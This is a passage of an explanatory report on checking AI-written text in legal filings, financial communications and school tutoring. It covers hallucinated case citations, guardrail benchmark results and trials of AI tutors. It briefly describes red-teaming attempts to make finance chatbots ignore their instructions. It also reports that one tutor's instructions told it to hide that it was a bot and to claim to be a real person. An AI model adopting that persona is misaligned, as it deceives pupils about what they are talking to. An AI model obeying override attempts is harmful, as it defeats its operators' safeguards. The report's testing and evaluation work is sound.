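The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca* in New York in 2023. Two lawyers filed a brief containing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge asked for copies, they supplied texts that ChatGPT had also written, according to Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had defended the cases instead of promptly admitting the mistake. A check must therefore compare the draft with a source independent of the model that wrote it.

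In *Ayinde*, England's leading decision, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases, and a judge ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. She denied using AI for her research. Sharp concluded that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or lied in her denial, and that either would be contempt of court. The court chose not to bring contempt proceedings, but warned that public criticism alone would rarely be enough in future. Burges Salmon reports that, in a case heard alongside it, the court referred to his regulator a solicitor who had relied on legal research his own client did with AI tools.

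Penalties in 2026 ranged widely. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer had to pay $2,500, and Elrod wrote that the lawyer would probably have paid less if she had been candid. Rose (2026) reports in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* that an English tribunal struck off a registered foreign lawyer in September, ending his right to practise. He had used misleading AI-generated quotations and citations to defend himself against disciplinary charges.

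Large organisations make these errors too. The international law firm Pinsent Masons referred itself to the English regulator in May, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026). In November, Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026) reported that England's public prosecutors had again cited a case that does not exist. The court called this "unsatisfactory" but found it made no difference to the result.

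### What the count of cases leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had recorded 2,334 cases of invented material in legal filings worldwide by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His database includes a case only if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on invented material, though he makes a few exceptions. For a false citation to count, an opponent or judge must notice it, the court must write about it, and Charlotin must find the decision. He finds American decisions most easily because court records are more accessible in the United States.

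The database therefore cannot show how often AI drafts contain errors. It omits errors that nobody noticed, cases that settled first, and mistakes in contracts and advice. Subtle errors are probably the most under-counted, because a judge may mistake an AI's misreading of a case for an ordinary bad argument. Many entries also don't involve lawyers. When Elrod looked in February, the database had 239 American cases involving lawyers, excluding people who represented themselves.

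Elrod wrote then that the problem was getting worse, but Charlotin's more recent counts fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. He credits better models and tools, and says that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

Part of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. The database grew by 879 cases between May 17 and November 23. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, only about 700 of those decisions date from that period, so Charlotin must have added well over 100 older ones. The figures for the most recent quarters will probably rise in the same way. The fall could also mean that errors have become harder to spot, as *Fletcher* suggests.

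### Research tools sold as reliable

Legal publishers offer lawyers tools that retrieve real judgments before the model answers, as a safer alternative to general chatbots. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal publishers in America. They fixed their method in advance and wrote roughly 200 legal questions. They included false assumptions in some questions to see whether the tools would correct them.

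The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if the cited source did not support it. A correct rule linked to an irrelevant case therefore counted as a hallucination. So did a wrong answer based on a real case, such as one that a later court had overruled, even though a groundedness test would pass that answer.

By this standard, the tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. The University of North Carolina law library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites these figures. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated more often.

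Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had initially tested the wrong product, and the researchers later added the right one. The company also said that its own tests, based on how customers use the product, showed about 90% accuracy. That is a reasonable objection to using the study's figures as an error rate for everyday work, since lawyers rarely ask questions designed to mislead their software. LexisNexis replied that it had promised reliable links to cited cases, not perfect answers. That promise covers only one of the five tests, whether the authority exists.

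The tests took place in 2024, and the products have changed since. In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI published results for ChatGPT and three other legal research tools. Each answered about 80% of roughly 200 questions correctly, compared with about 70% for lawyers. An error rate of about 20% is within the range that Magesh and colleagues found, but the questions, products and scoring all differed, so the two studies don't show how much any one tool has improved. Models released in 2026 should do better, but a lawyer who files 15 citations from a tool that is right 98% of the time still has about a one in four chance of filing at least one wrong citation, if the errors are independent.

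### What a lawyer's signature certifies

A lawyer who signs a filing in an American court certifies that, as far as the lawyer knows after a reasonable inquiry, existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the filing's legal claims. Will wrote in *Leiske* that a lawyer cannot hand this duty to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the AI tool and the task, but relying on a tool's output without appropriate checking could breach the existing duty of competence. In England, Sharp wrote that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it in advice or court filings.

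Opinion 512 also covers confidentiality, which affects the design of a check. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a US Justice Department lawyer who uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform, including two covered by a court's protective order. A law firm that sends its drafts to another company's judge model needs to make sure it isn't disclosing confidential material in the same way.

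Courts disagree about whether lawyers should also have to make a separate statement about AI. The court in *Fletcher* considered requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used AI or that a person had checked the text, but decided that the existing rules were enough. One American state changed its rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", the UNC library reports. In one Delaware case, a judge ordered a man who represented himself to name the AI tool, highlight the passages it wrote and swear that they are accurate, according to Ropes & Gray.

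A certificate makes it harder for a lawyer to claim ignorance, but the lawyer can sign it as carelessly as the brief. Brinsa reports that the lawyer who signed the brief in *Leiske* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 and excused the firm because of its safeguards. Excusing firms on that basis rewards them for having a policy, whether or not anyone follows it. A log of who opened each judgment and which passage they linked to each claim would be better evidence of a check than either the policy or the certificate.

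### A law firm that may not propose case law

In May 2025, England's Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, the country's first law firm to provide its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Users upload invoices and contracts, and the system drafts letters and court documents, according to Slaughter and May.

The SRA approved the firm on the basis that the system cannot propose case law, which the regulator considers a high-risk area for language models. The regulator thereby imposed an output control that bars one kind of text and allows the rest. This makes the five tests for cited cases largely unnecessary, because software only has to confirm that a draft contains no case citation. The restriction is a minor limitation in this field, since a claim for an unpaid invoice usually depends on the documents. It would be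 much harder to accept in an appeal, where the argument consists largely of earlier cases.

Garfield can still get the amount, the interest, the dates or the debtor's name wrong. Software can compare most of these with the uploaded documents. The client must also approve every step, which helps because the client knows whether the debtor has paid, though not whether the claim is legally sound. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

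At first, the firm's founder personally checked every output, but the Law Gazette noted that this would not be viable if the service became popular. If it does, the firm will have to rely more on sampling and its software, and the SRA will need to know how many errors each catches.

Garfield also gives no advice on the merits of a case, according to The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*. This avoids another kind of legal judgement that is hard to check with software. But a business with a hopeless claim could receive well-drafted documents, pay the court fee and lose.

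## Financial advice: what a check must establish

An accurate sentence about an investment can still break the law, so a check must do more than confirm every fact. Software can look up facts such as a fund's past returns as easily as it can look up a court judgment.

In an invented example, an AI system writes, "The Northmere Bond Fund has paid 5% a year since 2022 and is a good choice for steady income." Even if the figure is right, the sentence gives only the benefit. It omits that the fund's price usually falls when interest rates rise, so someone who sells after a fall could lose more than the income they received.

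A model could make the sentence worse without adding anything false. If it writes "and you will get 5% next year too", the firm has made an unlawful promise, even if the fund later pays 5%. The model might instead add that a bank is about to buy the company that runs the fund. If the firm knows this only because it is advising the bank, it has disclosed confidential information that a reader could illegally trade on. A groundedness test would pass this addition because the firm's files support it. A company without permission to give advice also breaks the law if it tells a particular saver that the fund is right for her, even if the fund does suit her.

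### The main rules as tests

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body, regulates American brokers and can fine or expel them. FINRA's *Communications with the Public* describes two principles behind its Rule 2210: firms' messages must be fair and balanced, and investors must not receive misleading information. The rule also forbids promissory claims and misleading omissions, and requires explanations that suit the audience.

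In the United States, investment advisers must follow the marketing rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Gehrmann and colleagues' summary, advisers' marketing may not be untrue, unsubstantiated, misleading, unbalanced or unfair, and may not omit anything that changes the meaning. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires communications to be "fair, clear and not misleading".

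| Test | What software can settle | What needs more information or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The firm can support every figure | Whether each number matches the fund's data for the stated dates | Whether someone chose those dates to flatter the fund |
| Benefits and risks are balanced | Whether a risk statement is present | Whether this reader will give it enough weight |
| Nothing important is missing | Whether the text covers a list written for this type of product | Whether a fact outside the list would change the reader's mind |
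| The text promises no return | Whether it contains words such as "guaranteed" | Whether "income you can count on" amounts to a promise |
| It discloses nothing confidential | Whether it names a company on the firm's restricted list | Whether the information is already public |
| It makes no unauthorised recommendation | Which permissions the firm holds | Whether the message recommends something to this reader |
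| A supervisor has approved it, if necessary | Whether the log contains the approval | Whether the supervisor read the text carefully |

Balance is the hardest of these to automate. A firm could divide it into narrower questions, as Pitis and colleagues recommend for judge models: whether the text mentions income or a return, whether it also states that the investor could lose money, and whether that statement is beside the claim or on the last page. But a draft could pass all three and still mislead by reporting only the fund's best years.

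Lists of forbidden phrases can also become outdated when rules change. FINRA long restricted forecasts of investment performance, but the SEC has now allowed brokers to project performance and targeted returns, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns*. A filter that blocks every forecast would therefore stop some lawful letters. The firm needs a check that can distinguish a reasoned projection from a promise, which is much harder than searching for the word "will".

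### Where guidance becomes advice

Guidance explains a person's options, and advice recommends one of them. In Britain, a firm needs the FCA's permission to make a personal recommendation about an investment. A recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for a particular person or bases it on that person's circumstances. For example, "Bond funds pay income and can fall in value" is guidance, while "You should move £20,000 into Northmere" is advice.

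The sentence "People in your position often choose a bond fund" is harder to classify. It may be general information when a chatbot writes it on a public page, but it looks much more like a recommendation when the chatbot has just asked for the customer's age, savings and retirement date. The check therefore has to cover the whole conversation.

A disclaimer isn't enough to show that financial advice is acceptable either. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, the general safety benchmark AILuminate accepts specialised advice as long as the model adds a disclaimer. They consider this a sensible minimum for the supplier of a general-purpose model, but say it may not match the rules for a financial firm.

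Britain recently created a category between guidance and advice, partly because so few people pay for advice. The FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) estimates that the markets for advice and guidance underserve about 23 million people. Under the new regime, called targeted support, an authorised firm can suggest a course of action designed for a group of customers with common characteristics. Such groups include people who are drawing down their pensions too fast, saving too little for retirement or leaving excess cash in a current account, according to Pension Policy International's *The FCA Is Overhauling UK Pensions Advice, But Will Savers Benefit?* The regime took effect on April 6, 2026. *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 19 firms had permission to offer it by December 2.

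The suggestions in targeted support are ready-made, as Freshfields' *FCA unveils near-final rules for targeted support in pensions and retail investments* explains, so they suit automated control unusually well. A firm can write each suggestion once, have its compliance staff approve it, and have the software send those exact words. If a language model instead rewrites the suggestion to fit a customer's divorce and mortgage, the firm may have made a personal recommendation without permission.

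A firm that sends only approved wording still has to decide who should receive it. Suppose a customer has £40,000 in a current account, and the software puts her in the group with excess cash. If she plans to use the money as a house deposit next month, investing it would be a bad suggestion. Her account doesn't show this plan, so the firm would have to ask her.

From June 2, 2027, new FCA rules will also make it easier to give advice on a single decision, such as how to invest some savings. Wraight explains that such advice is still a personal recommendation and must be suitable, but that the firm need not review all of the customer's finances or use complex questionnaires about attitudes to risk. It should consider the information relevant to that decision.

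A narrower scope gives a check fewer facts to confirm, but somebody still has to decide which facts are relevant. A customer's credit card debt, for example, may matter to a question about investing even if she never mentions it. Software can more easily confirm that the firm has explained the limits of its service. That explanation matters legally because the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints, said it would generally not regard the narrower approach as unfair if the firm had explained it clearly and followed the FCA's rules.

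### The same sentence for three readers

Suppose an American broker's AI system sends the Northmere sentence to an analyst at a large pension fund, prints it in an advertisement, and puts it in a letter to Mr Alvarez, a retired customer.

| | Analyst | Advertisement | Mr Alvarez |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of message under FINRA's rules | Institutional communication | Retail communication | Correspondence, and probably a recommendation |
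| Supervision | The firm's procedures for institutional messages | Usually a supervisor's approval before use | The firm's procedures for correspondence, usually without prior approval |
| Main weakness | The 5% has no source, and may be before or after fees | The reader learns of the income but not the risk | Nothing shows that the fund suits him |
| What the check needs | The fund's data and proof that the reader works for an institution | The fund's data and a list of its main risks | His income, savings, other investments and plans |

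The analyst knows that bond prices fall when interest rates rise, so the missing warning matters less to her. The sentence must still be fair and balanced, and she would want to know how the firm calculated the 5%. A reader of the advertisement could take "steady income" to mean that the fund is as safe as a savings account. A prominent sentence about possible losses would largely correct that misunderstanding.

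The same warning wouldn't be enough for Mr Alvarez. Because the firm addresses him by name, "a good choice" means a good choice for him. Gehrmann and colleagues note that brokers must act in the best interest of ordinary investors, while a looser standard of suitability applies to institutions. A balanced and accurate letter could still recommend the wrong investment if Mr Alvarez needs the money next year to pay for a care home. A British broker would probably need permission to give advice, because permission for targeted support would not cover a personal recommendation.

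How a firm must supervise a message can also depend on how many people receive it. A message to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days counts as correspondence, and one to more than 25 counts as a retail communication, according to A-Team Insight. If the AI system sends the sentence to 26 retirees within 30 days, the last letter can change how the firm should have supervised them all. Checking each letter separately would miss this, so the software has to keep a count. Counting is harder if the model words each letter a little differently, because someone must first decide whether 26 similar letters are one message.

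### What general-purpose guardrails missed

Gehrmann and colleagues tested whether off-the-shelf guardrails could recognise the content risks of investment firms and the technology companies that supply them. They first sorted those risks into 14 categories, grouped here by subject:

| Subject | Categories |
|---|---|
| Protected information | Confidential disclosure; personal information |
| Investment business | Impartiality, which covers recommending trades, prices or brokers; misconduct, such as using inside information, manipulating markets or bribery |
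| False or offensive statements | Answers built on an untrue premise; defamation; discrimination; offensive language; subjects that could cause embarrassing headlines |
| Straying from finance | Irrelevance; medical, legal and other non-financial advice |
| Attacks | Attempts to make the system ignore its instructions |
| Local additions | Risks specific to a jurisdiction; risks specific to a product |

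Firms would have to adapt this list, as Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledge. A company that sells market data may want its chatbot never to recommend a share, but recommending investments is an adviser's job. Firms would also need to add a separate category for text that gives an investment's benefits but omits its risks, which the list lacks.

The test data came from four red-teaming events, in which people with backgrounds in security, AI and finance tried to make question-answering systems misbehave. The systems drew on sources such as news and company filings. Trained annotators labelled 5,898 of 10,400 inputs and 772 of 7,340 outputs as unsafe. Specialists also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no guardrail should flag.

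The researchers ran four guardrail models twice, first with their original instructions and then with instructions expanded to cover the financial categories.

| Model | Unsafe outputs caught, original | Unsafe outputs caught, expanded | Ordinary questions flagged, original | Ordinary questions flagged, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 13% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
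| AEGIS | 11% | 12% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 2% | 25% | 0% | 32.8% |

With the original instructions, the best model missed 88% of the unsafe outputs. Only ShieldGemma improved much with expanded instructions, but it then flagged about 213 of the 649 ordinary questions. Of the outputs it flagged, about 190 were unsafe and roughly 880 were sound, a precision of 18%. Flagging outputs at random would have given 10.5%.

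ShieldGemma learned to flag requests for recommendations, such as "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a fund that tracks large American companies). Its recall on these requests rose from zero to 73%, although the scoring credited any flag, even one raised for the wrong reason. None of the models flagged a question about keeping breaches of environmental and social standards out of a quarterly disclosure. The question contains no alarming words, and a reader needs some knowledge of company reporting to see the problem.

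All four models are general-purpose and now old, dating from 2023 and 2024. The results are also an imperfect guide to ordinary client letters, because just over half of the unsafe outputs involved attempts to manipulate the system, and a firm's own staff would usually request letters in good faith.

### Checks trained on financial rules

A check trained on financial regulation does considerably better. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built one from 3,120 documents published by Chinese financial regulators. A language model extracted the prohibited conduct from each document, and software and experts sorted it into 35 kinds of violation. The team, most of whom work at Alibaba, then generated questions that asked for help with each kind of violation, and lawful questions in similar words. For example, "How to fabricate financial statements" became "How to identify fabricated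 financial statements". Several models answered the questions, other models labelled the answers, and the researchers trained a small model on the results.

Three financial experts labelled 1,020 question-and-answer pairs for the test. On a combined measure of precision and recall, where 100 is perfect, the scores for recognising unlawful answers were:

| Check | Score on answers |
|---|---|
| FinGuard | 85.4 |
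| Qwen3Guard, a general guardrail on its strict setting | 73.5 |
| GPT-5.1, given the same instructions as FinGuard | 64.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.9 |

Llama Guard 3 scored lower on answers than a check that flagged every answer, which would have scored about 47. FinGuard's score of 90.2 on questions is only about 6 points higher than flagging every question would have scored, because 73% of the test questions were unlawful. GPT-5.1 scored 74.3, well below that baseline of about 84.

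FinGuard can also learn an institution's own policies. Dou and colleagues gave it ten policy documents from new sources and trained it on questions it generated from them. Its score on 100 questions written by experts then rose from 68.4 to 93.6. All 100 questions were violations, so these scores mean it caught 52 before the training and 88 after. Because the test included no lawful questions, it could not show whether FinGuard had also begun to flag more of them, as ShieldGemma had.

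The training and test data are entirely in Chinese and reflect the rules at one point in time, so a British or American firm would have to repeat the work with its own country's regulations. Some disagreement over labels would probably remain, since the three experts initially agreed on only 86.9% of them. FinGuard also did better on violations of clear procedures than on those that depend on intent and context, and whether advice is "fair and balanced" depends heavily on context.

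A firm can also use a verifier that takes its written rules as input, but the one that Pitis and colleagues tested made too many errors to approve an advertisement on its own.

### How regulators treat AI-written messages

American regulators apply their existing rules to text that AI writes. FINRA reminded brokers of this in 2024 in Regulatory Notice 24-09. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Reminds BDs of Their Duties When Using AI* (2024) reports that the notice cites Rule 3110, which requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. The rules cover tools that a firm buys as well as those it builds, according to the law firm RumbergerKirk.

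FINRA's *Frequently Asked Questions About Advertising Regulation* adds that a chatbot's messages may count as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. The firm must supervise each message according to its category. These categories are hard to apply to a chatbot on a public website, because it writes its replies one at a time but may give much the same reply to thousands of people.

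FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) included a section on generative AI for the first time. Plyler (2025) writes in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*, a summary for the law firm Covington, that brokers should test their tools regularly, monitor both prompts and outputs, and keep chatbot messages as the rules for each type of message require. A firm could also have compliance staff label a sample of these stored messages to measure how many faulty ones its check releases. In December 2026, FINRA again asked brokers to tighten their controls on AI, as Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*.

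Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reports that firms are using AI more than ever but that few have adopted clear policies on human oversight. A policy alone would do little to show that reviewers catch errors, given how many the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed. Banks must also manage the risks of their models under separate rules.

Some SEC enforcement has concerned what firms claim about AI, rather than what AI writes to their clients. In March 2024 the SEC announced penalties totalling $400,000 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false and misleading statements about their use of AI. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. A check on marketing drafts should also cover such claims. If a chatbot tells a client that it watches the market for her day and night,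 the firm has made a factual claim that it must be able to prove.

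## Education: what a check must establish

A pupil who asks for the solution to an equation needs to learn how to find it, so a correct answer can be the wrong thing for an AI system to write. This differs from banking, where a customer who wants a suitable investment doesn't need to learn how to choose one.

Suppose a 13-year-old is working on 3x + 5 = 20 and types "what's x" into the school's AI tutor. The model drafts, "x = 5. Subtract 5 from both sides to get 3x = 15, then divide by 3." The draft is accurate, clear and harmless, but the pupil can copy it without thinking and then be unable to solve the next equation.

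A better reply might be, "What could you do to both sides to get rid of the 5?" But if the pupil has already tried three times and is close to giving up, a worked solution may teach more than a fourth hint. A teacher who asks the same question while preparing an answer sheet should just get the answer.

In maths, the software often has the correct answer on file and can search the draft for it. In this example, a search for "5" would also flag the good hint, because 5 appears in the equation too. A search for "x = 5" would avoid this but miss "so x must be five". An English essay has no stored answer, so a judge model would have to assess how much of a pupil's paragraph on *Macbeth* the draft has written for them.

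A series of hints can also give away the whole solution. "Subtract 5 from both sides", "That leaves 3x = 15" and "Now divide by 3" are each a single step, but together they give the pupil every step. A check that reads one message at a time would pass all three.

### Seven tests

| Test | What one reply can show | What else the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether a sum or a date is right | The question, and a teacher's judgement in subjects open to interpretation |
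| Suitability for age | Reading level and explicit content | The pupil's age and any special educational needs |
| Giving away the solution | Whether the full answer appears | The whole conversation, including earlier hints and the pupil's attempts |
| Distress and referral | Whether the reply points to an adult who can help | The pupil's messages, and how their use has changed over weeks |
| Manipulation and emotional dependence | Flattery, guilt or a claim to be a friend | The whole conversation, and how long and how often the pupil uses the product |
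| Privacy | Whether the reply asks for or reveals personal details | What the product stores and who receives it |
| Fairness in marking | Almost nothing | Marks for comparable work by other pupils |

A pupil's history would improve several of these tests, but the product would have to keep more information about a child to apply them.

AI's effects on learning can depend on a child's age and the skills the child is developing, according to a new guide to age-appropriate use described in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026). Spelling help that suits a 16-year-old's history essay could defeat the purpose of a seven-year-old's writing exercise.

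A school could test an AI system's marking by submitting the same essay under different names and comparing the marks, much as researchers varied patients' social details while keeping the clinical facts the same. The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate pupils' learning as high-risk. New York City will go further and prohibit teachers from using AI for grading, according to *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026).

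### England's product standards

England's Department for Education has published standards that cover most of these tests. *Generative AI*, last updated on January 19, 2026, sets out what AI products should do to count as safe for schools and colleges. The update added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

Under the filtering section, a filter for harmful and inappropriate content should keep working throughout a conversation, adjust to the pupil's age and needs, and catch such content even when it is misspelled, in an image or in another language. Testers can check much of this from outputs, for example by sending the same forbidden request at the start of a conversation and again after 50 messages.

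Under the monitoring section, products should log what pupils type and what the model replies, and alert staff to harmful searches or signs that a child is at risk. Teachers should also learn how long each pupil used the product and how often pupils asked it to do their thinking for them.

The section on cognitive development addresses the equation problem. Products should not give "final answers, full solutions, or complete worked examples by default". They should start with hints, ask the pupil to try a step, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. Software can confirm that the pupil typed something first, but it is harder to decide whether "is it 7?" is a real attempt or a guess made to unlock the answer. Pupils will also soon learn what the software accepts. The department also treats some actions as handing over the work, such as accepting an automatic suggestion of more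 than a few words. A check could find these actions in a log of the pupil's clicks but not in the model's text.

To discourage children from treating software as a person, products should avoid human names, avatars and phrases such as "I think", except in short role-play exercises. Software can search replies for such phrases, though it will raise some false alarms. Products should also have time limits, including one that the pupil cannot bypass.

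The mental health section lists signs of distress that products should detect. Some appear in the pupil's messages, such as a mention of self-harm or the phrase "no one will help". Others appear only in usage records, such as a rise in night-time sessions. The reply should always direct the pupil to human help, and the product should be able to alert the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for protecting pupils.

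These rules can conflict. If a pupil reaches the hard time limit and repeatedly refuses to stop, the product should end the session but also treat the refusal as a possible sign of distress. It would need to send the alert and show the pupil where to find help before locking the screen.

False alarms could also overwhelm staff. If a school's pupils have 5,000 conversations a week and the software wrongly flags 1% of them, the safeguarding lead receives about 50 false alerts a week, including some from pupils writing about *Romeo and Juliet*.

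The section on manipulation rules out flattery, guilt, unjustified confidence, pressure to keep up with classmates, and wording that steers pupils towards paid options. A judge model could look for most of these in a single reply, but it would need to see several to assess praise such as "Brilliant!", which is ordinary encouragement after one correct answer but flattery if it follows every answer, right or wrong.

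Some requirements concern the developer's conduct more than the text its product writes. Developers should publish a plan for monitoring effects on children's development, assess risks, handle complaints and involve experts in child mental health. Someone would have to read documents and question staff to verify any of this.

### Who verifies compliance

The standards are guidance and set no penalty for a product that falls short. Meeting them could help a company or school comply with binding law, including data protection law, the Equality Act and the Online Safety Act.

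The department makes the suppliers that deal with schools responsible for assurance, even for requirements that only a company further up the supply chain can meet. A small software firm may therefore have to vouch for a model that it did not build and cannot inspect. The standards name no outside certifier and set no error rates. They require only that filters work "effectively and reliably" and that testing be "sufficient". A supplier could claim to comply whether its filter misses one harmful request in 20 or one in 2,000.

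In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies suspects that many tools schools use or are trying out do not yet meet the new standards. He reports that pupils in a consultation wanted proof that tools are safe, accurate and fair before schools use them, and expected the government to provide it.

Suppliers should also have good evidence for their claims about their products, but a school would find it hard to judge that evidence. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 studies that pool earlier research on AI in education. All of them had reached positive conclusions, and the audit found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. A supplier could easily cite several of these studies to support its claims.

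### A chatbot with and without safeguards

A trial with nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey shows why the standards discourage ready-made answers. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) compared three groups of pupils practising maths. Two groups used tutors built on GPT-4: GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers. The third used only their textbooks and notes.

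| Compared with pupils who had no AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Grades in practice, with AI | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Grades afterwards, without AI | 17% lower | About the same |

If pupils who never had AI averaged 60 out of 100 on the later test, a 17% reduction would put the GPT Base group at about 50. Edutopia reports that many pupils in that group had asked for the answer. Pupils who used GPT Tutor largely avoided the loss, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that they scored no higher than pupils who had practised alone.

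The practice grades were therefore a very poor guide to learning. A supplier that measured pupils' grades only while they were using GPT Tutor could have advertised a 127% gain, although the later test showed no gain.

GPT Tutor's safeguards were instructions and teacher input that the model received before it wrote, not a filter on its output. Teachers described common mistakes and how to respond to them. The model also received the correct solutions so that it would not invent false ones, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in several ways, the trial cannot isolate the effect of withholding answers.

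A filter that blocked full solutions might have stopped pupils from copying GPT Base's answers, but it would not have given the model information about the mistakes pupils usually make. A model newer than GPT-4 would make fewer errors, but that would not help pupils who copy its answers.

### A tutor that teachers supervised

In 2025, Google and Eedi, a maths platform that British schools use, tested an arrangement in which a qualified teacher read every message before the pupil did. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes the seven-week trial of 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. When pupils made a mistake, one group received a written hint and the other got a chat session. In the chat, either a human tutor wrote the messages, or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted them and one of 17 tutors approved,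 edited or replaced each draft.

Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting edits of one or two characters, such as a deleted emoji. The most common reason for editing a draft (44% of edits) was the pace of the conversation. LearnLM often kept asking questions after a pupil had found the right answer and wanted to move on. A check for messages that give away the solution would have passed those drafts. Another 34% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 20% changed its tone.

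The researchers found no harmful content and only five factual errors, or 0.1% of drafts. In one, LearnLM misquoted a pupil's answer about the chance of snow. But they looked for errors among the drafts that tutors had changed, so the count misses any that tutors approved. If the tutors noticed only 30% of factual errors, the true number would be about 17, which is still less than one draft in 200.

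| After a mistake, share of pupils who | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in that unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The researchers emphasise the last row, where LearnLM's pupils did 5.5 percentage points better than those with a human tutor. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so LearnLM may have had no advantage. The interval may also be too narrow, because the 704 tutoring sessions in the comparison came from at most 74 pupils. The next topic followed on the same day, so the result is weak evidence about what pupils remembered a month later.

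The gain over written hints is more certain, at about 10 points (interval 4.6 to 15.4). Written hints are also the more realistic alternative for a school that can't afford tutors. But a teacher approved each LearnLM message in the trial, so its results don't establish how pupils would have done with LearnLM alone. Most of the tutors said LearnLM was most useful for letting them help several pupils at once, though the trial was not designed to measure how many more they could help.

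The version of LearnLM in the trial would not meet England's current standards. Its instructions gave it a human name, told it to hide that it was a bot, and included a sample reply telling rude pupils that they were speaking to a real person. The trial ended before the department added its rules against this. A teacher was supervising, and pupils had been warned that tutors might use AI. Still, nobody knows whether pupils would have worked as hard for a tutor that openly presented itself as software.

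### Does withholding the answer help?

The Turkish trial suggested that guarded tutors were the right approach. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review published in March, concluded that tools with teaching safeguards showed more promise than general chatbots. By November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues had more than twice as many studies, and the evidence was less clear.

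Their update covers 52 studies that could test cause and effect, from a collection of 1,686 papers. AI appeared more likely to help when pupils used it to understand material than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Several of the new studies bear directly on the rules about hints and attempts:

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| American college students received the answer and an explanation at once | They did better than students whose chatbots gave hints first |
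| American college-level students had to attempt a task before using AI | No significant benefit |
| Spanish university students had AI access only at selected points | Higher reading scores than with unrestricted AI, but no clear difference from having no AI |
| American middle school pupils had an AI tutor and had to get three answers in a row right | Better results on the material they had practised |

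The first two results are evidence against requiring every product to withhold solutions by default. But they come from adults who had chosen to study, and a 13-year-old with homework to finish may be more tempted to copy. Walker and colleagues suggest that the quality of the guidance may matter more than whether a tool counts as educational. Teachers supplied GPT Tutor's guidance, while the hint-giving chatbots in the college study generated their own.

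England's rule is therefore a reasonable precaution for children, but a product could follow it and teach them nothing. To find out whether a product works, a school has to test pupils later without it. Even the best current studies rarely test pupils more than a week later, and Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether gains last over longer periods.

### The bans in New York and Los Angeles

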